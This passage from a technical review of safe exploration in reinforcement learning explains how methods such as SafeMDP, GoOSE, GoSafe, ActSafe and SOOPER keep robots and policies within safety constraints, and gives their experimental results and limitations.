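An agent can also stay close to what it knows by limiting the states it enters instead of the noise in its actions. In SafeExplorer, the backup policy takes over when the robot's distance from its upright position exceeds a radius that starts small and grows steadily during training.

Daneshmand and colleagues compared the growing radius with four constant ones, expressed as percentages of a maximum set for each robot. The table gives the average number of falls, with the final reward in brackets:

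| Radius | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 25% | 1,400 (3,053) | 4 (990) | 2,010 (2,852) |
| Constant, 50% | 3,487 (2,272) | 8,233 (1,322) | 390 (5,409) |
| Constant, 75% | 5,038 (3,154) | 17,854 (724) | 813 (5,558) |
| Constant, 100% | 3,746 (3,904) | 25,700 (469) | 1,466 (5,817) |
| Growing | 15 (3,855) | 866 (2,698) | 830 (5,509) |

On HalfCheetah, the largest constant radius was so wide that the backup policy never took over. The growing radius ended up about as wide, but the robot fell only 15 times with it, compared with 3,746 times with the constant radius. The early restriction apparently gave the robot time to learn to balance before it could move freely.

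On Ant, the smallest constant radius almost eliminated falls, but the robot learned little. On Go1, the smallest radius caused more falls than any other, so a tighter limit is not always safer. A constant radius of 50 per cent worked best there, with fewer than half as many falls as the growing radius and almost the same reward. But a user would have to find that value first, and searching for it on a real robot would cause falls.

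The number of falls also depends on how the radius grows. In a separate test on Ant with a larger maximum radius, there were 1,058 falls with steady growth, 1,120 with logarithmic growth (which is fastest at the start), 5,796 with growth in four jumps, and 30,305 with the radius held constant at its maximum. These results support widening the limits gradually, but the radius limits which states the robot may enter, not how much noise is added to its actions.

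The exact counts are uncertain. A separate batch of ten runs with the main settings gave 33 falls on HalfCheetah instead of 15, and 423 on Ant instead of 866. Training the backup policy also caused falls. If these are counted towards a single run, the reduction compared with standard PPO shrinks from 255-fold to 21-fold on HalfCheetah, from 43-fold to 2-fold on Ant and from 21-fold to 2.8-fold on Go1. Reusing the backup policy for several training runs would spread these falls across them.

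### Changing the noise from state to state

An agent can also vary its noise within an episode. In *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty-Driven Adaptive Exploration*, Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis (2026) draw each action from a distribution centred on the current policy's choice, with a spread that grows with the agent's uncertainty about the state. In one version, the uncertainty is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of earlier visits to the state, much like the uncertainty bonus described earlier. If the spread is proportional to this uncertainty, a state visited 100 times gets a tenth of the spread of a state visited once.

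In their example, an agent must cross a frozen lake by the only safe path and falls into a hole if it strays. Suppose the agent already knows the first 40 steps. If it takes a random action 5 per cent of the time, it has an 87 per cent chance of taking at least one during those steps, so it often leaves the path before it reaches the part it still has to learn. If the noise instead increases with its uncertainty, the agent can repeat the familiar steps almost exactly and explore afterwards.

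This avoids pointless failures on the familiar part of the path, but it adds the most noise where the agent knows the least about the danger. PI-SRL instead stops adding noise in unknown states and returns to the baseline policy. If a failure only ends a simulated episode, exploring at the edge of the known path may be worth the risk. On a real robot, the baseline policy is the safer choice in unknown states. Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis report preliminary results in which some versions of their method explored safely.

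None of these experiments compared independent noise with correlated noise, so they don't show how much drift adds to violations.

### Small changes within a measured margin

Instead of adding noise to individual actions, an agent can make small random changes to the parameters of its policy. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses such changes to train policies, including a language model, from judgements of how helpful and harmless their behaviour is. The expected harmlessness score must stay above a threshold. The method, ZO-LBPG, compares the results of several slightly changed policies with those of the current policy to estimate which direction of change would be an improvement.

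The changed policies must also satisfy the constraint, so the method keeps the changes within a safe radius, where they use at most half of the current policy's margin above the threshold.

The method also keeps the current policy away from the threshold. It maximises

expected reward + η·Σ log(margin),

where the sum runs over all the constraints and η is a small positive number. The logarithm falls without limit as a margin approaches zero. Its slope is 1/margin, so the push away from the threshold is ten times as strong at a margin of 0.05 as at 0.5. The agent uses a pessimistic estimate of each margin, and limits each update so that it uses up at most half of any margin.

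Chen and colleagues compared ZO-LBPG with ZPGPD-HF, which also makes small random changes to the policy but adjusts the weight of each constraint in response to violations. The first test was a small artificial problem with six states, three actions and three constraints. Both methods started from a safe policy and ran for 2,000 updates, with ten runs at each of two levels of noise in the judgements. Of the ZPGPD-HF policies, 67 per cent broke a constraint at the lower noise level and 69 per cent at the higher one. None of the ZO-LBPG policies did, including the slightly changed ones it tried along the way.

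The second test used a language model with 3 billion parameters, and the methods adjusted only eight parameters added to it. Simulated evaluators judged its answers. Over 300 updates, 43.5 per cent of the policies from ZPGPD-HF had an estimated harmlessness score below the threshold, compared with none from ZO-LBPG. ZO-LBPG raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, while ZPGPD-HF reached 2.94.

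The violation rates for ZPGPD-HF count only the policy after each update, not the slightly changed policies it tried between updates, so the updates themselves took the policy past the threshold. Small random changes don't keep an agent safe if the policy being changed can move into the unsafe region.

The guarantee for ZO-LBPG also requires many human judgements. The bound on their number grows as 1/ε⁸ for small ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε sets how far the final policy may be from the best one. Halving ε multiplies the bound by about 256. Individual answers can still be harmful because the constraint applies to an average.

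### Where the safety estimate has to be right

An agent that stays close to an intended policy also needs to know less about which actions are dangerous. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) studies an agent that has an intended action for each state. The agent takes that action if it is in its estimated safe set, and otherwise takes the closest action in the set.

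The critical set contains the actions that lead to failure and are at least as close to the intended action as the nearest viable action is. If the estimated safe set includes the nearest viable action in every viable state, the agent provably chooses correctly in all of those states exactly when the estimated safe set contains no critical actions, so mistakes about other actions don't matter.

Suppose the roof robot can safely take the bend at up to 0.75 metres per second, and its intended speed is 0.9. The nearest safe speed is 0.75, which is 0.15 away, so the critical set contains all speeds above 0.75 and up to 1.05. If the robot wrongly classifies 1.2 as safe, it still chooses 0.75, because 0.75 is closer to 0.9. Wrongly classifying 0.5 as unsafe makes no difference either. If the intended speed is 0.6, which is safe, the critical set is empty.

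The more noise the robot adds to its intended action, the wider the range in which its safety estimate must be accurate. Suppose it intends a speed of 0.6, and noise raises this to 0.85 before it checks the speed against its estimated safe set. The nearest safe speed is 0.75, which is 0.1 away, so the critical set extends from 0.75 to 0.95. If the robot draws its intended action uniformly from all actions, every unsafe action is critical. If it adds the noise after the check, the final action can fall outside the estimated safe set, and the theorem no longer applies.

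This supports local exploration, but it doesn't mean the agent learns the critical set safely. Massiani and colleagues recommend following the intended policy greedily because the agent then keeps trying critical actions until it has excluded them. Without a model, it learns from the resulting failures.

They tested this on a simulated spaceship that has to hover, using the Gaussian process method of Heim and colleagues to estimate the safe set. The ship followed a simple linear control rule for 20 episodes of at most 10 steps. It started with a cautious estimate and failed four times, the last in episode 15. After 196 samples, its actions differed from the best safe ones by 2 per cent of the action range on average and by at most 10 per cent. Its estimated safe set was still 43 per cent too small, but the control rule didn't need most of the missing part.

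A second run drew the intended actions uniformly at random. After 197 samples, the estimated safe set was only 9 per cent too small. Of these studies, this one comes closest to comparing local with uniform exploration, but Massiani and colleagues do not report how many times the second run failed.

A failure ends an episode early, so missing samples hint at how often each run failed. Twenty episodes of 10 steps would produce 200 samples. The run with the control rule fell four samples short and the random run fell three short, so at most three of the random run's episodes ended before their last step. The random run may have failed more often than that, because a failure on the last step would not reduce the count. These figures do not suggest that following the control rule was safer. The estimated safe set filtered the actions in both runs, so neither shows what happens when an agent samples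 without any check.

The theorem assumes that the intended policy stays the same, but a reinforcement learning agent keeps changing its policy to earn more reward. Massiani and colleagues point out that the critical set changes with the policy. If the roof robot raises its intended speed from 0.9 to 1.2, the critical set grows to include speeds up to 1.65. Its previously harmless mistake about 1.2 now makes it take the bend at that speed and violate the constraint.

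## How can an agent enlarge its safe set without leaving it?

An agent can explore by testing only actions it has already certified as safe, instead of adding random noise. If it chooses tests whose results could certify more actions, its estimated safe set can grow outwards from a known safe start. These methods have formal guarantees against violations, but they can waste many tests on actions that don't matter for the task. They also cannot reach a safe region too far from their data.

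### How SafeOpt chooses its tests

Starting from its known safe actions, called the seed, SafeOpt repeats four steps, as Baumann, Marco and colleagues explain in *GoSafe* (2021):

1. It calculates upper and lower confidence bounds on the reward and cost of each action.
2. It adds an action to the estimated safe set if the action lies within the safe radius of a member, calculated from that member's highest plausible cost.
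3. From this set it selects the actions that could be the best, and the expanders, which are actions whose measurement could certify something outside the set.
4. It tests the most uncertain of the selected actions.

An action could be the best if the upper bound on its reward is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set. If one action earns at least 5, an action that earns at most 4.8 cannot be the best, and SafeOpt tests it only if it is an expander.

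The agent uses an optimistic estimate of an action's cost to decide whether the action is an expander. In the earlier example of the safe radius, the cost of a safe action lay between 0.5 and 0.9, so the agent had to assume 0.9 and the radius was only 0.05. If a test showed a cost of 0.5, the radius would grow to 0.25, so the action is an expander if an uncertified action lies within 0.25 of it. The optimistic estimate adds no risk, because the agent uses it only to choose among actions that have already passed the pessimistic check.

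### Three rounds on a small grid

SafeOpt can jump to any action in its set, but a robot has to drive from one state to the next. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extended the method to such problems. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, adds a state only if the state's worst-case cost is within the limit and the robot can reach it in one step from the current set and return through certified states.

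Suppose the roof robot explores eight squares in two rows. The cost is the slope of a square, which must not exceed 10 degrees. The true slopes, which the robot does not know, are:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | 2 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Row B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The slope changes by at most 6 degrees between neighbouring squares, and the robot's sensor is accurate to within 1 degree. These two known facts replace the Gaussian process that SafeMDP would use. The robot can drive in either direction between any two neighbouring squares, except that a kerb lets it roll down from A1 into B1 but not climb back.

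In round 1, the robot starts on A1, the seed, and reads a slope of 2 degrees, so the true slope is at most 3. The neighbouring squares A2 and B1 can slope at most 9 degrees, so both pass the cost check. Squares two steps away could slope as much as 15 degrees, so they fail. The robot can return from A2 but not from B1, whose only other exit leads through the uncertified B2, so it adds only A2 to the safe set.

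**Round 2.** The slope of A2 could be anything from 0 to 9 degrees. If it were close to 0, the robot could certify the squares next to A2, so A2 is an expander. The robot drives there and measures 3 degrees, so the true slope is at most 4. A3 and B2 can therefore slope at most 10 degrees, which is just within the limit. The robot can also leave B1 through B2, so it adds A3, B2 and B1 to the safe set.

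In round 3, B1 is no longer worth measuring, because both of its neighbours are already in the set and it is too far from the other squares to certify them. A3 and B2 are equally uncertain, and the robot happens to pick A3. The robot measures 7 degrees there, so the slope is between 6 and 8. A4 could slope up to 14 degrees, so it stays outside the set. A3 stops being an expander, because even at 6 degrees it could not certify a neighbour, since 6 + 6 is more than 10. The robot measures B2 next.

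SafeMDP takes the shortest route through certified states to its next measurement. It stops when no expander's uncertainty exceeds a chosen accuracy ε.

### What the guarantee requires

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeMDP never visits an unsafe state. After a finite number of measurements, its safe set also contains every state that an agent could certify from the seed with measurements accurate to ε, and only states that it could certify with perfect measurements.

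The proof assumes a finite number of states and a correct map of where each move leads. If the kerb were missing from the map, the robot could trap itself in B1 in the first round. The seed must be safe, and the robot must be able to travel between any two states in the seed without leaving it. The designer must also know limits on how fast the cost can change, on the measurement noise and on the norm of the cost function.

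Finally, the safety margin must follow the formula in the theorem. With δ = 0.05, the formula can require a margin of about 90 standard deviations at the first measurement, whereas Turchetta and colleagues used a fixed margin of about 1.4 in their experiment.

That experiment simulated a rover on a terrain model of Mars, in an area of 120 by 70 metres with a steep hill and a crater from which the rover could not escape. The researchers removed one part of the method at a time, and let each version run for 525 iterations or until its first unsafe move:

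| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move |
| No return check | Soon reached a state with no safe way to its next target |
| No cost check | Crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |
| No preference for expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |

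The rover needed both checks to explore safely. But this result came from a single map, and the researchers had to tune the Gaussian process to make exploration safe and effective. They also set the limit at 25 degrees although the rover could climb 30, and this 5-degree reserve may have made up for the narrow margin.

The last version in the table chose its tests only by how much the agent would learn from them. Uncertainty is usually measured by entropy, which is ½ log(2πe·s²) for a normally distributed prediction with standard deviation s, so the agent picks the safe action with the largest s. Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024), in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*, add the entropies for reward and cost, which favours tests that are informative about both. An action with standard deviations of 3 and 3 then beats one with 1 and 8, because 3 × 3 is more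 than 1 × 8. This rule suits an agent that needs an accurate model of its current safe set. It ignores whether a result could certify anything new as safe, which is probably why the rover made so little progress with it.

### Exploring only towards the goal

SafeMDP keeps measuring until it has established the whole boundary of its safe set. Suppose the robot has certified a 21-by-21 block of squares on a larger roof as safe, and its goal lies to the east. The block has 80 edge squares, but only those near the route to the goal matter.

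*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduces GoOSE, an algorithm that avoids this waste. It is an add-on to an ordinary algorithm that ignores safety. GoOSE keeps a pessimistic set of states that are safe in the worst case, and an optimistic set of states that further measurements might still certify. The ordinary algorithm proposes a target from the optimistic set. If the target is also in the pessimistic set, the agent goes there.

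Otherwise, GoOSE ranks the uncertified states by how useful they are for reaching the target, for example by the length of the shortest possible route through them. It finds the highest-ranked state that a measurement inside the pessimistic set could certify, then takes the most uncertain of the measurements that could certify it. It repeats this until it has certified the target or ruled it out. If the target is ruled out, the ordinary algorithm proposes another.

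In the worst case, GoOSE needs as many measurements as a method that explores everything, but only if the ordinary algorithm keeps proposing targets that require them. In 800 simulated grid worlds, it found a first safe path to the goal with 2.5 times fewer measurements than SafeMDP. The savings were larger in 64 tasks on bigger maps of Mars. The table gives the results as a percentage of those for SafeMDP, and includes SEO, an earlier method that also explores towards a goal:

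| | GoOSE | SEO |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements before the first path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the route travelled while exploring | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per iteration | 37.8% | 518% |

SEO travelled far less because it plans short routes, but it isn't guaranteed to find a path even if one exists. Turchetta and colleagues suggest that GoOSE could also travel less by giving distant states lower priority. They fitted the Gaussian process for each Mars map to 1,000 noisy measurements from random locations, which a real mission might get from satellite images. A robot without such data would have to start with less reliable settings.

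### Practising on something similar

GoOSE and SafeMDP require the outcome of each move to be known in advance. In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021) drop this requirement and allow moves to have random outcomes. They compare their agent to a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground. A step has the same effect on both ropes, so the walker can learn on the low one how to cross the high one.

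The Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE) algorithm needs a function that matches similar situations and a limit on how much their outcome probabilities can differ. ASE counts the outcomes of actions in safe states to predict what the matching actions would do elsewhere. It first plans the best route under optimistic assumptions. If it cannot yet show that the whole route is safe, it tries only the actions in safe states that it needs to certify the route's uncertain steps and a way back from them.

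Roderick and colleagues prove that, with high probability, ASE never takes a dangerous action and makes only a limited number of clearly suboptimal choices. Their assumptions are strong:

- The agent knows in advance which actions are immediately dangerous, though not which ones lead to danger later.
- It starts in a safe set where it can move around freely, and it can travel between any two safe states in a reasonable time.
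- Every step on the way back from a new safe action resembles something the agent can already practise.
- The agent knows a minimum probability for any outcome that can occur at all.

The agent needs the minimum probability because it must see every possible outcome of an action before it can call the action safe. If no outcome has a probability below 10 per cent, 44 tries reduce the chance of missing any particular one to less than 1 per cent.

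The researchers tested ASE on a grid of islands surrounded by dangerous squares and on a simple platform game. ASE took far fewer suboptimal steps than the other safe methods, including a version of ASE that expanded its safe set in every direction. Their proof does not account for this reduction, so the only evidence for it is these two small simulations. None of the safe methods reached a dangerous state. Three standard algorithms that used the same analogies but ignored safety reached between 83 and 5,016 dangerous states on average, depending on the algorithm and the task.

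### When the robot may skid

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* extends GoOSE to moves with random outcomes. It reverses ASE's assumptions, so the agent knows the probability of each outcome but has to learn which states are dangerous.

In the version for grids, the robot may make a move only if every square where it could land is certified and has a way back. A square has a way back if some action there might bring the robot closer to the previous safe set and cannot take it outside the certified squares. If the robot skids, it stays among certified squares and tries again, so it eventually returns with probability 1. The algorithm removes squares that fail this check and repeats the check, because removing one square can block the way back from another.

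For continuous states, the method drops the return check because tracking such sets becomes too difficult. It checks only that the whole spread of likely landing points is safe, so the robot may end up stuck. A third version handles a robot arm that has to push past objects of unknown weight without tipping any of them more than 18 degrees. The baseline in each test was a version of GoOSE that ignores randomness but checks each intended move before making it:

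| Task | Runs per method | Violations, GoOSE → new method | Goal reached, GoOSE → new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 80 | 65% → 0% | 35% → 100% |
| Continuous | 425 | 49.8% → 6.8% | 41.8% → 70.4% |
| Pushing objects | 55 | 50.9% → 0% | 36.4% → 76.4% |

In the grid task, the robot moved as intended only 35 per cent of the time, and otherwise slipped diagonally. The researchers attribute the remaining violations in the continuous task mainly to poor settings for the Gaussian process. When they let the robot narrow its safety margin whenever it got stuck, it reached the goal in 88 per cent of runs, but violations rose to 9.9 per cent. When they lowered the estimate of the randomness in the task with objects, the arm reached the goal slightly more often, but 3.6 per cent of runs ended in a violation.

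### Where expansion stops

Even with perfect measurements, a certified set may not grow to include every safe state. On the small grid, later rounds would certify B3, which slopes 5 degrees. But its neighbour B4 could slope as much as 5 + 6 = 11 degrees, so the robot never enters B4, even though B4 actually slopes only 6 degrees.

A Gaussian process has a similar problem, because its predictions return to their starting values far from the data. In the earlier example of the bend beside the ledge, the prediction for an untested speed was a slide of 15 centimetres with a standard deviation of 6. With a margin of two standard deviations, the upper estimate is 27 centimetres, which is above the limit of 20. Further runs at low speed don't change this estimate for much higher speeds. If the limit were 30, every speed far from the data would pass the check, whether or not it was safe.

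Li and colleagues calculate how far such a method can reach. In their notation, an action is safe if its value is at least T, and the prediction without data is zero. After N measurements, the probability that the Gaussian process assigns to a new action being safe is at most

Φ((Nδ/σ² − T) / √(k − Nδ²/σ²)).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, k is the variance before any data, and δ is the largest covariance the new action can have with a measured one. With the usual kernels, δ shrinks towards zero as the new action gets farther from the measured ones, and the bound falls towards Φ(−T/√k), the probability of safety without any data.

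Their example has two safe regions more than 0.7 apart. The agent has 10 measurements in one of them, with T = 0, σ = 0.1 and k = 1. To certify an action with a margin of two standard deviations, it needs a safety probability of about 97.7 per cent. Under the formula, it cannot reach that probability at distances greater than 0.563, so it cannot certify the second region.

The reach in the formula grows with the number of measurements. With 100 measurements instead of 10 and the same settings, it would be about 0.72, so the theorem alone might no longer rule out the second region. But the formula is a worst-case bound, and Li and colleagues point out that the actual reach is usually shorter. In their illustration, more data from the first region left the certified set almost unchanged.

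### Data from a related task

One way to reach a separate region is to use data from a similar system, such as a simulator or an earlier model of the same engine. Li and colleagues fit one Gaussian process to both systems, so that a safe result on the first raises the estimated safety of the same action on the second. They counted how many separate safe regions each method explored on average in three kinds of artificial problem:

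| Method | Random functions, one input | Random functions, two inputs | Branin function |
|---|---|---|---|
| No related data | 1 | 1.29 | 1 |
| Related data used only to choose the model's settings | 1.22 | 1.07 | 1 |
| Joint model of both systems | 1.79 | 2.77 | 2 |

The joint model reached more regions in every case, but the researchers had kept only problems in which each safe region of the new system had a matching safe region in the old one. The method assumes the two systems are correlated. If they aren't, the joint model may do no better than a model without the extra data, or may fit the new system badly. A misleading simulator could also make an unsafe region look safe.

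A flexible joint model can be overconfident as well. On data from a real engine with 13 inputs, the most flexible version initially classified too many unsafe actions as safe and improved only after 100 new measurements. A simpler version did not have this problem, and its last round of training took 19 seconds, compared with more than an hour for the most flexible version.

### Trials outside the set with a backup ready

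GoSafe (Baumann et al.) reaches separate safe regions by trying controllers that it has not certified as safe. It monitors the machine during each trial and switches to a safe controller if the machine comes close to violating a safety constraint.

GoSafe first runs SafeOpt from the machine's normal starting state. It then tests certified controllers from other starting states to learn from which states each one keeps the machine safe. After these two steps, it tries controllers from anywhere in the range. If the machine reaches the edge of the set of states from which a backup is known to work, the backup takes over and GoSafe marks the trial as interrupted. It may repeat the trial later if that set has grown. When an uncertified controller completes a trial without interruption, GoSafe adds it to the safe set and uses SafeOpt to explore around it.

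This works only if danger builds up slowly enough, and the agent measures its state often enough, for the backup to prevent a failure. The safety proof relies on the same kind of confidence bounds as SafeOpt. GoSafe is guaranteed to find the best controller only if that controller keeps the machine within the states from which a backup works. It would interrupt a controller that briefly leaves those states, even if the controller was safe.

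Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe by tuning two controller settings on a real pendulum, a pole that a rotating arm has to keep upright, and the pole never fell. They ran SafeOpt for 20 trials and spent another 100 learning where the backups worked. In the search that followed, a backup had to take over in most trials, but GoSafe eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller than the best in the first.

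A standard method that only discourages violations found a similar controller much faster, after 28 trials in one run and 18 in another, but it failed 10 times in the first run and 7 in the second.

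## How do methods that learn a model of the environment explore safely?

An agent can use its data to learn a model of the dynamics, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. It can then simulate a whole policy and estimate its safety cost before running it. Early in training, many different models fit the data, so a cautious agent runs a policy only if every plausible model predicts an acceptable cost. In experiments, such agents explored widely with few violations, but most of them started with a safe policy or with data collected beforehand.

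### Testing a policy in simulation

Suppose the roof robot drives towards the ledge at 1 metre per second and has to decide when to brake. It knows from its data only that the brakes slow it by between 0.8 and 1.2 metres per second each second, so its stopping distance could be from 42 to 63 centimetres. If it brakes 60 centimetres from the ledge, some plausible models predict that it will stop in time and others that it will fall, so it rejects that policy and brakes at 70 centimetres.

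The robot can then practise braking in the middle of the roof, where mistakes do no harm. If this narrows the estimated deceleration to between 0.95 and 1.05, the longest plausible stopping distance falls to 53 centimetres, and braking at 60 centimetres passes the check even though the robot has never tried that policy. This works only if the brakes behave the same way near the ledge. If the surface there might be wet, the model has to allow for weaker braking.

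SafeOpt and its variants instead learn the cost of each controller from trials of similar controllers. This limits them to controllers with a few adjustable settings, whereas a dynamics model can be used to test any policy, including a large neural network. But the model's prediction errors add up over a simulated episode, so a small error can become a large one in the predicted cost.

### How ActSafe chooses policies

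*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that first explores to learn the dynamics and then maximises reward. The algorithm must keep the expected total cost of each episode at or below a limit d. The theoretical version is given the reward and cost functions and learns the dynamics with a Gaussian process.

Let m(s, a) be the predicted next state and u(s, a) the standard deviation of that prediction. A model f is plausible if

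|m(s, a) − f(s, a)| ≤ b·u(s, a)

for every state and action, and for every component of the next state. The agent discards a model for good once the data rule it out. The pessimistic cost P(π) of a policy π is the highest expected cost that any remaining model predicts.

ActSafe starts with a set of policies known to be safe. It adds a policy π if the set contains some policy π′ for which

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d,

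where D is an upper limit on how much more π could cost than π′. This is the safe radius again, with policies in place of actions. D allows for the direct effect of different actions on cost, and for the different states they lead to.

D can be far too large to be useful. Suppose an episode has 10 steps, each with a cost of at most 1, the noise in the dynamics has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the cost and the next state each change by at most 1 per unit of change in the action. If π differs from π′ by only 0.01 at every step, D is 10.1, which is more than the maximum total cost of an episode. D falls to about 0.1 only when the difference shrinks to 0.0001.

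In the first phase, ActSafe ignores reward. It picks whichever policy in the safe set has the largest expected total of u(s, a) over an episode, so it explores where its model's uncertainty is greatest. The resulting data lower the pessimistic costs, which lets more policies into the safe set. In the second phase, the agent looks for the policy in the set that earns the most reward.

As and colleagues argue that an agent that only seeks reward may never find the best policy. If that policy lies outside the initial safe set, the agent has to collect data that could show it is safe, even where doing so brings no reward.

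### What ActSafe guarantees

As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy ActSafe runs satisfies the constraint. They also prove that it finds a nearly optimal policy after n exploratory episodes, if

n / (γₙ·bₙ⁴) ≥ K·(H + 1)·T⁶ / ε².

Here T is the number of steps in an episode, γₙ measures how much the data can reveal about the dynamics, and K is a constant for the problem. The final policy's return is then within ε of the return of the best policy that H rounds of expansion could reach. If γₙ and bₙ stayed constant, halving ε would require four times as many episodes, and doubling T would require 64 times as many.

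The proof assumes at least one known safe policy, limits on how fast the cost and dynamics can change, and a known bound on the norm of the dynamics. As on the grids described earlier, the method may never reach some good policies because no chain of certified policies leads to them.

### How ActSafe performed

As and colleagues first tested ActSafe with Gaussian processes on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. The pendulum incurred a cost when it rotated too fast, and the cart when it moved too far from the centre. The agents explored for ten episodes and then used what they had learned to plan the swing-up.

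ActSafe incurred no cost during exploration. A version that used the average prediction instead of the worst case incurred costs, as did OPAX, an algorithm that explores to gain information without any safety constraint. Both earned more reward than ActSafe.

For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues used neural networks and departed from the theory in several ways:

| | Theory | Deep-learning version |
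|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Standard deviation from a Gaussian process | Disagreement between several neural networks |
| Pessimistic cost | Highest cost under any plausible model | Predicted cost plus disagreement times a tuned weight |
| Starting point | A set of known safe policies | 200,000 steps with no penalty for unsafe behaviour |

The safety proof doesn't cover this version. If all the networks make the same mistake, their predictions match and the agent adds no safety margin.

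In the main tests, a simulated robot had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. The average cost had to stay below 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. ActSafe violated this limit far less than the three other algorithms tested, LAMBDA, BSRP-Lag and CPO, but earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA.

All the algorithms had the same warm-up of 200,000 steps. That is only 4 per cent of the 5 million training steps, but it covers the period when the agent has learned least. The results therefore don't show how safely ActSafe would explore if it had to learn from scratch.

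ActSafe's low violation rate was due to its logarithmic barrier as well as its pessimism. The barrier, like the one in ZO-LBPG, keeps the policy away from the limit. When As and colleagues replaced the barrier with another common way of handling constraints, the agent violated the limit during training despite the same warm-up.

They also tested the agent under changed dynamics. It trained for 300,000 steps in one simulation and then moved to another with different motors and floor friction. Without pessimism and the barrier, it did not always stay safe after the move. Pessimism helped but sometimes reduced the reward.

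### Seeking information within a safe set

ActSafe seeks out the states and actions where its model is most uncertain, even if they are far from anything it has tried, but it runs only policies that pass its pessimistic safety check. In the tests with Gaussian processes, violations appeared when the researchers removed the pessimism but kept the search for information. This suggests that the check matters more for safety than staying close to the current best action.

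In a harder version of the cart task, with reward only near the goal, one agent explored by taking uniformly random actions. It was unsafe at first and learned a worse model than ActSafe, because its actions rarely led to informative states.

The safety constraint also made exploration more efficient in this task. ActSafe learned the dynamics well enough in 1 million steps because it had a smaller region to explore, while OPAX had not done so by then but succeeded after 1.25 million. This advantage depends on the useful states lying within the safe region, as they did here.

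None of these experiments included an agent that added small noise to a safe policy, so they don't show whether local exploration would have caused more or fewer violations than ActSafe.

### SOOPER and its prior policy

ActSafe may earn little reward during its first phase. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* introduces SOOPER, which explores and seeks reward at the same time. It starts with a prior policy, a safe but cautious baseline learned from a simulator or recorded data. The prior policy also serves as the backup policy.

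At each step, the learned policy proposes an action. The agent takes it only if

cost so far + γᵗ·Q(s, a) < d.

Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes action a and then follows the prior policy. The factor γ, just below 1, gives later costs less weight. If the total reaches d, the agent takes the prior policy's action instead.

Suppose the limit is 10, the agent has incurred a cost of 6, and γ is close enough to 1 to ignore. An action with a pessimistic future cost of 3 brings the total to 9, so the agent may take it. An action with a pessimistic future cost of 5 would bring the total to 11, so the prior policy takes over. The agent accepts an action only if the prior policy can still finish the episode within the limit, so the learned policy doesn't have to be safe itself.

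SOOPER estimates Q by simulating the prior policy in its average model and adding λ·u(s, a) to the cost of each step. The proof requires

λ = C·(γ/(1 − γ))·(1 + √k)·b/σ,

where C is a bound on the cost and the kernel, k is the number of state variables and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For C = 1, γ = 0.99, k = 4, b = 2 and σ = 0.1, λ is about 5,900. An uncertainty of just 0.001 would then add about 6 to the cost of a step that can really cost at most 1. With such a large λ, the prior policy would take over almost all the time. In the experiments, λ is a setting that the researchers choose.

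The proof also makes the strong assumption that, from every state the agent might reach, the prior policy's expected future cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy. A prior policy that is safe only from its usual starting positions may not be able to rescue the agent from other states.

### Planning without a constraint

SOOPER improves its policy in simulation, where violations do no harm. A simulated episode ends as soon as the prior policy would take over, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior policy would earn from there.

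Suppose the prior policy would earn another 4 points after taking over, while a route that avoids the takeover would earn 7. The agent learns to avoid the takeover because the other route earns more. The planning problem therefore needs no separate cost constraint, and standard reinforcement learning algorithms can solve it.

When the researchers removed these early endings, the agent did not learn to avoid the prior policy. It still incurred high costs on the cart task and in a simulated car. With the early endings, the prior policy took over less often as training continued.

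SOOPER also adds an uncertainty bonus to the reward, which encourages the agent to collect data that could make more policies safe. Its regret after N episodes is at most of order

Γ^(7/2)·√N,

where Γ measures how much about N log N observations can reveal about the dynamics. Under this bound, the average loss per episode shrinks to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7). The result covers reward lost throughout training, whereas ActSafe's guarantee covers only the final policy. It assumes that the best policy has at least a little slack.

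### How SOOPER performed

The deep-learning version of SOOPER measures uncertainty by how much its neural networks disagree, and it learns the reward and cost functions as well as the dynamics. The researchers tested it on five simulated tasks, including walking, balancing a pole and driving a car around obstacles. They trained each prior policy with slightly wrong dynamics, such as a pole of the wrong length, then let the agent continue learning with the correct ones.

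Experiments on five tasks compared SOOPER with SAILR, which also uses a backup policy, and with CRPO and a primal-dual method, which do not guarantee safety during training. All the methods started from the same prior policy. SOOPER kept the average cost within the limit throughout training on all five tasks, and it earned at least as much reward as any other method that stayed within the limit.

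The researchers then trained a real remote-controlled car to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a physics simulator. Over five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward and satisfied the constraint throughout. The cost of hitting a tyre depended on the car's kinetic energy, so the car could have touched a tyre gently and still satisfied the constraint.

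Another experiment tested whether the prior policy did more than prevent violations. The researchers made the goal in a navigation task harder to find by halving its size. An agent that started from the prior policy but used a simple braking manoeuvre as its backup stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER. Agents that learned their policy from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes, even when the prior policy was available as a backup.

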